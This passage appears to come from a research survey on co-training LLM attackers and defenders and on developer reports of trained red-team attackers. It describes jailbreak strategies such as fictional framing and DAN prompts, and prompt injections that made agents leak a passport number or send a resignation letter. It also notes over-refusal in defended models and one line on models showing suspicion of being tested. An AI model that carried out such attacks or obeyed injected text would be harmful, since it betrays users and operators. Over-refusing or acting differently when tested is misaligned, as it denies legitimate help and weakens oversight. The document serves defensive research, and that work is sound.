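A retrained attacker often beats a defence that withstood older attacks. The developer can then train the defender on the new attacks, retrain the attacker, and repeat. Co-training does this within a single training run, where the attacker trains against the current defender and the defender trains on the current attacks. For language models, this is the closest equivalent to the image-classifier training described in the previous section, where every update used attacks on the latest weights.

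### The game and its two objectives

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe co-training as a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. The attacker π<sub>A</sub> writes a message *x*, the defender π<sub>D</sub> gives a reply *y*, and a reward model returns a score *r*, which is negative if the reply is unsafe:

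$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's average score is at least zero whatever the attacker sends. The defender could score zero by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score can't be lower than that. If some message pushed its average below zero, the attacker would switch to that message, and the game would not be at equilibrium.

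A defender can be safe on average and still occasionally give a harmful reply. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an equilibrium in which the defender replies as well as possible to every message, including those the attacker never sends. Every reply is safe at that equilibrium. Both proofs rely on the reward model to define safety, and neither paper shows that training reaches the equilibrium. Wen and colleagues say that computing their equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models.

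A defender that refused every request would also be safe, but useless. When Liu and colleagues tested another defence, LLM-LAT, on Llama-3.1-8B, it removed almost all harmful replies, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

AdvGRPO, the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, prevents this with a helpfulness reward. Half of the defender's training requests are harmful and half are harmless. In simplified form, the two objectives are

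$$\text{attacker: }\max\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[A+\tfrac{1}{2}P\right]$$

$$\text{defender: }\max\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[1-A\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[H\right]$$

*A* measures how fully the reply achieves the forbidden goal, and *P* rates the attacker's message for fluency and for keeping to its goal and assigned strategy. *H*, the helpfulness reward, is the reply's relevance multiplied by its level of detail. All three run from 0 to 1. The defender receives 1 for refusing a harmful request and about 0 for refusing a harmless one, so refusing everything yields only half of the maximum. The trainer normalises each kind of score separately before combining them, because otherwise a score that varies little would have almost no influence.

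### Three designs

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. The attacker wins if the defender answers the harmful request or refuses the harmless one. Sharing one model saves memory, but Wen and colleagues argue that the two objectives pull the shared weights in conflicting directions.

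*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models. A judge picks the better of two outputs, because language models compare outputs more reliably than they give absolute scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. During training, each model's outputs come from a running average of its recent weights, so each model faces an opponent that changes more smoothly.

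In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues also abandon the zero-sum rule. The attacker earns its reward when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. If the attacker instead received the opposite of the defender's reward, it could score well by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

AdvGRPO also trains two models, but with GRPO, and switches between them every ten steps. MAGIC had already alternated GRPO updates between two models, but all the defender's replies in a group answer the same attack. AdvGRPO reruns the whole exchange for each rollout, so a reply may get a high advantage only because the attack it answered was weak.

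AdvGame's ablations suggest that training the attacker alongside the defender matters less than one might expect. The table gives attack success rates for a Qwen2.5-7B defender. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN consists of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
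| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one output at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The defender made most of its gains even when the attacker never got better at attacking. Training the attacker properly lowered attack success rates by a further 0.4 to 8.1 points. The comparative judge and the averaged weights made a much larger difference.

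Self-RedTeam's ablation shows a larger effect of adaptation on one test, WildJailbreak. The attack success rate against a 14B model fell from 74.2% to 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and to 37.2% after self-play, with the same extra training on ordinary conversation in both conditions. On DAN, self-play made almost no difference (10.6% against 10.4%).

### Results for a Qwen2.5-7B defender

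All three methods have results for this model. Each cell shows the rate before and after co-training. The first two rows come from Paulus and colleagues and the last two from Bullwinkel and colleagues:

| Method | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 31.6% → 16.8% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 100% → 98.4% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
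| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare AdvGRPO's final rates directly with AdvGame's, but the two teams used different judges and got different results even for the unmodified model. On WildJailbreak, the final attack success rate was 21.2% for AdvGRPO and 8.5% for AdvGame. Relative to each team's own baseline, AdvGRPO removed 75% of the successful attacks and AdvGame 88%, so AdvGame still leads, but by less. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, AdvGRPO answered 93.6% and AdvGame 81.2%. Each was only one or two points below its own baseline, so the gap comes mostly from the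 different baselines.

The main drawback is that the trained defenders answer fewer harmless requests that imitate the style of attacks. On WildJailbreak's set of such requests, the AdvGRPO defender trained against the 14B attacker failed to answer 11.2%, compared with 0.8% before training, so part of its greater resistance may be general caution. AdvGRPO's helpfulness reward uses plain harmless requests, which gives the defender little practice at recognising harmless requests that look suspicious. AdvGame does provide this practice, but its Llama-3.1-8B defender still went from answering 98.8% of the WildJailbreak requests to 69.9%. General knowledge changed little under AdvGRPO, with the MMLU score falling from 73.5% to 73.3%.

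The strength of the initial attacker also seems to matter. AdvGRPO normally starts co-training with an attacker that has already learned to write single-message attacks. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started with an untrained attacker, the average success rate against the finished defender rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench, from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak and from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN. They argue that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so the defender soon wins almost every exchange and GRPO has little left to learn from.

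That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three runs per condition. The standard deviation on WildJailbreak was 16.9 points without the trained attacker, so the 10-point difference is about the size of its standard error. The HarmBench results are more consistent and support the explanation better.

### Gaps in the tests

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the reported AdvGRPO defenders only on single-message attacks, and the success rates above come from static test sets. They had also trained multi-turn attackers, but they report no test of them against the finished defenders.

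The other two teams did use attacks that respond to the target. Training AdvGame's Qwen defender reduced PAIR's success rate from 45% to 7.2%, TAP's from 48.8% to 10% and GCG's from 61.6% to 25.3%. The success rate of AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per goal, fell from 55.6% to 11.3%. This last result is the least informative, because the defender was trained to resist that attacker.

Liu and colleagues also tested a multi-turn attack, X-Teaming, and self-play helped much less against it. On their 7B Qwen model, self-play lowered PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5%, a relative fall of 39%, but lowered X-Teaming's only from 88% to 80%, a relative fall of 9%. On this model, resistance to single messages evidently did not carry over well to conversations.

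None of the three papers trains a fresh attacker against the finished defender in its main tests, although *The Attacker Moves Second* calls for this kind of test. Shah and colleagues ran such a test, but on defences that had not been co-trained. The attacker left at the end of co-training may be a poor substitute for a fresh one, because it has adapted to a long series of earlier defenders and may use only a few kinds of attack.

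### How the attacks become repetitive

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attacker almost always ended up presenting the request as part of a work of fiction. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this narrowing in three co-training runs with a 14B attacker and a small defender. After 24 attacker updates, the embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of attacks on the same goal were 37% to 39% closer together than those of the untrained attacker. Over the same period, the share of goals achieved on the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that used hypothetical framing made up 14% of the successful attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

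GRPO's advantage formula suggests why this happens. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), attacks with the most common opening words eventually made up about 85% of the total. They succeeded about 62% of the time, and the other attacks 52%. Ignoring differences between goals, the mean reward is 0.605 and the standard deviation 0.489, which gives these average advantages:

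$$\text{common opening: }\frac{0.62-0.605}{0.489}=+0.03\qquad\text{others: }\frac{0.52-0.605}{0.489}=-0.17$$

This is close to Tava's measurements, which averaged near zero for the common opening and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the others. Training thus discourages approaches that work more than half the time because another works slightly more often. Nothing in the reward encourages a second method. Tava did not measure how each update changed the probability of particular attacks, so the records are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

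In the follow-up, an adapting defender only delayed the attacker's loss of spread, though it might have been expected to prevent it by blocking the attacker's favourite method. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its original spread with co-training and 50% against a frozen defender, but after 24 updates the figures were 55% and 52%. Halving the attacker's learning rate left 71%. The length of the delay is uncertain because each condition had one run, and the first two runs had already diverged by 16 points before their settings differed.

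Self-RedTeam gave a more encouraging result. An attacker trained against a fixed defender put 86.3% of its attacks into a single tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. The two results may differ because Tava's defender learned less. It took only about 12 small optimisation steps after every second attacker update, and late in training more than half of the attacks still worked. An attacker gains nothing by abandoning a method that still succeeds. In Self-RedTeam, the defender trained continuously and the attacker's success declined. But Self-RedTeam also lets the model reason privately before it writes, and self-play without this reasoning produced the least varied attacks, so the defender's learning may not fully explain the difference.

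### Varied wording without varied strategy

A common remedy for repetitive output is to keep the model's token entropy high. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. This cannot distinguish a choice of words from a choice of strategy. Suppose one attacker always uses the same cover story but picks its first word at random from eight options, while another picks at random from eight different strategies, each with its own first word. Both have an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08, at that position.

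Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two such remedies while training attackers against a frozen GPT-4.1. One adds a bonus when entropy over the first five tokens falls too low. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, rebalances the updates to keep entropy roughly constant.

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
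| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher means more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered the attacker's success rate by ten points, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. The researchers read the attacks and found that the bonus had mostly changed the setting, for example from a novel to a documentary or a training course. Every version still placed the request in a harmless-looking scenario, and the attacker kept its usual fictional framing under entropy balancing.

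### Measuring variety

Self-BLEU and similar measures depend only on wording, so they can miss a loss of variety in meaning. In Tava's follow-up, a measure based on three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout, while the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal fell by about half in two of the three conditions.

Embeddings have a different weakness, which is that they can reflect an attack's goal more than its strategy. In *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of attacks that shared both goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.717 with one embedding model. Changing the strategy lowered the average only to 0.649, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.347. An attacker can therefore look diverse only because its goals vary. To avoid this, testers can compare attacks only when they share a goal, or remove the part of the embedding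 that identifies the goal, as Song and colleagues do.

Strategy labels come closest to telling a developer what they want to know, but broad categories hide similarities between the attacks within them. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of strategies became more balanced even as the attacks within each category grew more alike. A tester needs both strategy labels and a measure of the distance between attacks within each strategy.

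### Rewards for new strategies

CoFiBreak builds both measures into the reward for a multi-turn attacker. A judge labels the strategies in each conversation. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of strategy *k* in one conversation and $\bar p_k$ its average share in the GRPO group, the strategy reward is

$$R=-\sum_k p_k\log\bar p_k+0.3\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The first term favours strategies that are rare in the group, and the second slightly favours conversations that concentrate on a few strategies. A conversation that relies entirely on one strategy scores 0.22 if that strategy has an 80% share and 3.00 if it has a 5% share. Another reward favours attacks whose embeddings, with the goal removed, differ from those of other recent attacks.

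Only reasonably effective attacks qualify for these rewards. In a test on 30 goals, removing that threshold increased variety further but lowered the success rate for one attempt from 66.7% to 41.3%, because an attack can easily be original without succeeding.

With the threshold, attacks could become more varied without becoming less successful. For the same number of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA on three commercial models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). On Claude Opus 4.6, it achieved 52.8% of HarmBench goals within ten attempts, compared with SEMA's 24.5%. But Song and colleagues trained only an attacker, so the effect on a defender remains untested.

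Diversity rewards can also make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a diversity term increased both variety and success on unfamiliar kinds of goals in one configuration. The same term made training collapse in the configuration that had worked best without it, and the researchers could not explain why.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change what the attacker is trying to do. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the outputs with the highest reward. A GFlowNet learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

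$$P(x)=\frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'}R(x')}$$

A perfectly trained GFlowNet uses each attack in proportion to its reward. If only two attacks existed, with rewards of 0.62 and 0.52, it would use them 54% and 46% of the time instead of abandoning the second. Because this rule applies to individual messages, a strategy that can be worded in many ways would still dominate one with few wordings. The GFlowNet would also produce messages that fool the judge, in proportion to the rewards they receive.

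Another option is to vary the opponents. Besides the pool of targets mentioned earlier, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest giving the attacker several sets of instructions or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training, but they tested none of these. Song and colleagues' results give some reason to try a pool, since the most successful strategies differed between models. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional contexts, and Claude Opus 4.6 to requests for step-by-step instructions. A pool would help less if one strategy worked on every model in it, because the attacker could settle on that strategy.

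### From a narrow attacker to an exposed defender

A defender learns only from the attacks it receives. If nearly all of them use a fictional framing, it can get a high reward by treating that framing as a sign of harm, without getting better at recognising harmful requests in general. It may then fail against attacks that look different and refuse harmless requests from novelists.

Bullwinkel and colleagues offer the first part of this as a hypothesis to explain their defender's weak result on DAN, where the attack success rate fell only from 39.3% to 24%. They also stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because they feared the defender would overfit to a narrow set of attacks. The hypothesis is consistent with the results for WARD, the detector described in the previous section, which resisted variations on familiar attacks but failed on a new kind. A comparison of two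 attackers for PIPETTE by He and colleagues also gives it some support, though the differences were mostly small.

The DAN result has other possible explanations. AdvGame's Llama defender shows a similar pattern, with the attack success rate falling from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak but only from 49.3% to 42% on DAN. AdvGame took its training requests from WildJailbreak, so the defender may have done best on the kind of request it was trained on. No experiment has yet varied the attacker's diversity while holding its success rate fixed.

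In such an experiment, researchers could co-train one group of defenders against attackers rewarded only for success and another against attackers that also earn CoFiBreak's strategy reward. They would match the two groups on the attackers' success rates, the number of attacks and the share of harmless requests. They would also exclude one family of strategies from all training and use it only in the final test. If results varied as much between runs as AdvGRPO's did on WildJailbreak, about five runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% significance level.

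Each trained defender should then face new single-turn and multi-turn attackers, trained by the procedure in the previous section. Shah and colleagues also tested their attackers on the cases used in training. This is a harder test for the defender because the attacker has practised on its exact target, as a real attacker can. Testing the defender on harmless requests, framed in the ways the attackers use most often, would show whether it had learned to recognise harm or only the framing.

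If the defenders trained against more varied attacks did better on the excluded family, and still answered as many harmless requests as the other defenders, that would directly support the hypothesis. If both groups failed on that family equally often, variety among the training attacks would not be enough, and developers would have to find the missing strategies some other way.

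## Company reports on trained attackers used against deployed systems

Academic researchers usually attack models that they run themselves or use through a paid API. Developers can attack their own finished products, with more computing power and access to internal records. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published results from such attacks since 2025. Most concern prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text instead of conversing with the target.

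### Google's repeated attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its own models. The attacker tried to make Gemini leak private details from a user's conversation while it summarised an email or a calendar invitation. The attacks it describes used search methods, not reinforcement learning, to revise the planted text in response to feedback from the target. A program measured success by checking whether Gemini had called the right function with the private information in it, which avoids most of the judging errors described earlier. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

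Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks and ran the search again on the new model. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best planted text obtained the user's passport number:

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
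| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the mean fall in percentage points over the six comparisons. But a real attacker would use whichever method works best, and the highest success rate of any method fell by 46 points with email and by only 5 with the calendar, a tool that Google had left out of the training attacks. TAP also needed fewer queries than before (2,160 in both tests, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0).

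Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in a static test, where the success rate on 1,799 saved prompts fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness. Adding an instruction not to reveal private information cut TAP's calendar success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same instruction had limited TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so the instruction accounts for most of the protection. It could also stop the model from sharing information that the user wants shared. None of these tests included the other guardrails in Google's products.

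### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning against the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type for the user. Before planting text, the attacker could test drafts in a simulator and read the agent's actions and its private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

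OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users. It reports that the attacker found strategies its human red-teamers had not. It gives no success rate, number of attempts or compute budget, and does not explain how it judged success. The post is good evidence that training found real failures and that the company acted on them, but it does not show how much the update helped.

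*GPT-Red*, published seven months later, gives more detail. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to attack a range of other models, using about as much compute as it spends on reinforcement learning for a recent production model. Programs and language models checked whether each attack kept to the rules and achieved its goal. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, *GPT-Red* reports that the trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

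Training explains only part of that gap, because GPT-Red could also test draft attacks on the target before submitting one. GPT-5.5 without the attack training roughly matched the humans when it couldn't test drafts, and did much better when it could.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, the attacker achieved all three of its goals on the live agent: it cut an item's price to 50 cents, had the agent order an expensive item and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results. One machine and three goals are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system whose design the attacker only partly knows.

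In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion to train attackers against a varied pool of defenders.

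### Conversations and guardrails in the 2026 system cards

In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a multi-turn test fairly close to DialTree's, with closed-loop attackers that Astra had not trained against. The failure rate for a budget of *n* attempts corresponds to ASR@*n*. Scoring depends on whether a reply could meaningfully help with a harmful request.

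OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers, but does not say whether it trained those attackers or only prompted them. OpenAI also switched off its production filters for the test, so the result applies to the model alone, not to the deployed product. GPT-Red is less informative about conversations because it had less training on multi-turn attacks and requests for forbidden content than on prompt injection.

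Static tests can exaggerate progress between models. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card explains that OpenAI built its static jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. However, half of the prompts in the card's tests come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which makes the high refusal rates more convincing.

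Anthropic's reports provide some of the few results with product safeguards switched on. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without the product's extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. One safeguard scans incoming data, and the other blocks dangerous actions. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 129 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

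Newer models do not improve on every test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version with stricter safeguards, though how reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers searched.

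### One model, many success rates

GPT-5.6 shows how much a published rate depends on the choice of test. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the results of a comparison by Anthropic, and the other figures come from OpenAI:

| Prompt-injection test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Saved human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
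| GPT-Red's direct injections, which come from the user | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios | below 4% |
| Strong attacks and new settings kept out of GPT-5.6's training | between 11% and 50% |
| 1,130 attacks collected by Gray Swan, 15 attempts, Anthropic's comparison | 20% |
| 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, 15 attempts, OpenAI's card | 27% |

These figures can all be correct. OpenAI chose the attacks in the fourth row partly for their strength, and some apparent failures there may be grading errors. The last two rows use different selections from the same security firm's collection. Therefore, Opus 5's 2% in Anthropic's comparison and Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's do not show which model is more robust.

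The meaning of a success rate depends just as much on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, and attempts are independent, the attacker would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.9959<sup>200</sup>, or 56%, of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the agent is far safer.

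### Repeated attack and repair

The companies' main advantage over academic studies is that they can attack a strong model, repair it and attack its successor. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its forerunners in training every main model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the accompanying post. On OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests, resistance then rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, a 94% drop in failures per query.

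That improvement may partly reflect familiarity, because Astra trained against the same kind of attacker. As a rough check, the success rate of the Gray Swan attacks over 15 attempts fell from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate per attempt would have fallen by about 72%, from 2.1% to 0.6%. The scenarios differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of familiarity, but it suggests that Astra did improve, though by less against attacks from other sources. Neither test used a new attacker trained against the finished Astra, and the Gray Swan attacks are a fixed collection.

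The developer also chooses the scenarios, sets the budget, runs the judge and decides what to publish. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing that same model. These are good reasons to want someone else to repeat the tests, though they don't make the results wrong. Gray Swan's involvement helps, but a test run with the developer is not an independent replication.

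### Why outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests

Outsiders can run smaller tests. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) attacked two Claude models with an automated attacker and no human expert. Its strongest search succeeded on 11.5% of goals against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. Successes usually came within one or two revisions, so testers with a modest budget can find failures in a leading model. The goals were requests for forbidden content, so the study does not check Anthropic's prompt-injection results.

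Repeating a company's own test is much harder. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because it would be dangerous if misused, and outsiders lack the private reasoning traces that OpenAI's Atlas attacker could read. Training a substitute in the DialTree-sized run estimated earlier would cost about $22,000 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Query limits or an account suspension could also end the run early.

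A tester who keeps their account may still be testing a different system. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and a red-teamer's account is likely to look like one. When Fable 5.2's filters block a request, a different Claude model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), so a judge that scores only the text would attribute the reply to Fable. Results also depend on the interface. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the model receives safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them.

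Models also change after release. According to the Astra card, its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones tested at launch. If an outsider's attack fails a month after publication, the original result may have been wrong, or the developer may have fixed the weakness. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release, and the corrections included a revised account of some safeguards. Anthropic listed the changes, so readers can work out which version a quoted claim came from, but they have no such record when a developer changes a model without announcing it.

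Government testers can avoid some of these barriers. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute was one of three outside organisations that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. But testing the underlying model does not measure Fable's filters. Anthropic also found that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in these two models' output than in that of its other recent models, so any test is a less certain guide to how they behave in ordinary use.

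### What developers could disclose

Developers could make their figures much easier to check without publishing a single attack. For each success rate, they could report:

- **The attacker:** whether it was trained or only prompted, which targets it practised on, and whether it could read private reasoning or probabilities.
- **The budget:** the number of queries used in training and in the test, with success plotted against the number of attempts per goal.
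- **The system:** the exact model version, instructions and filters, and which model answers when a filter blocks a request.
- **The judge:** its error rates on a sample read by people, including successes credited to the wrong goal, as in the bank's study.
- **The selection:** how many tests the company ran, how it chose the ones it reported, and whether a rate counts attempts or scenarios.
- **The repair:** the success rate before and after the change, with the attacker retrained against the new version.

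Google's 2025 paper already provides much of this, including query counts and a new search for attacks on the repaired model. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. This could make severity easier to compare across reports, but they would still need to state the attack budget for each success rate.

Publishing the attacks themselves is riskier, because they may also work on other models. A developer could instead give the attacks and the full logs to an independent auditor. Before training the next model, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the test set, a short code that would almost certainly be different if the file changed. This would show that nobody had swapped out awkward cases later. The auditor could then rerun a random sample of the test set on both the old and new models.

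Auditors would also need frozen copies of both versions and accounts exempt from suspension. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, already give some testers permission to attack, and an Anthropic system card lists a live bounty among its prompt-injection tests. But a bounty records only the attacks that people choose to submit, so the company would also have to record failed attempts to estimate a success rate.
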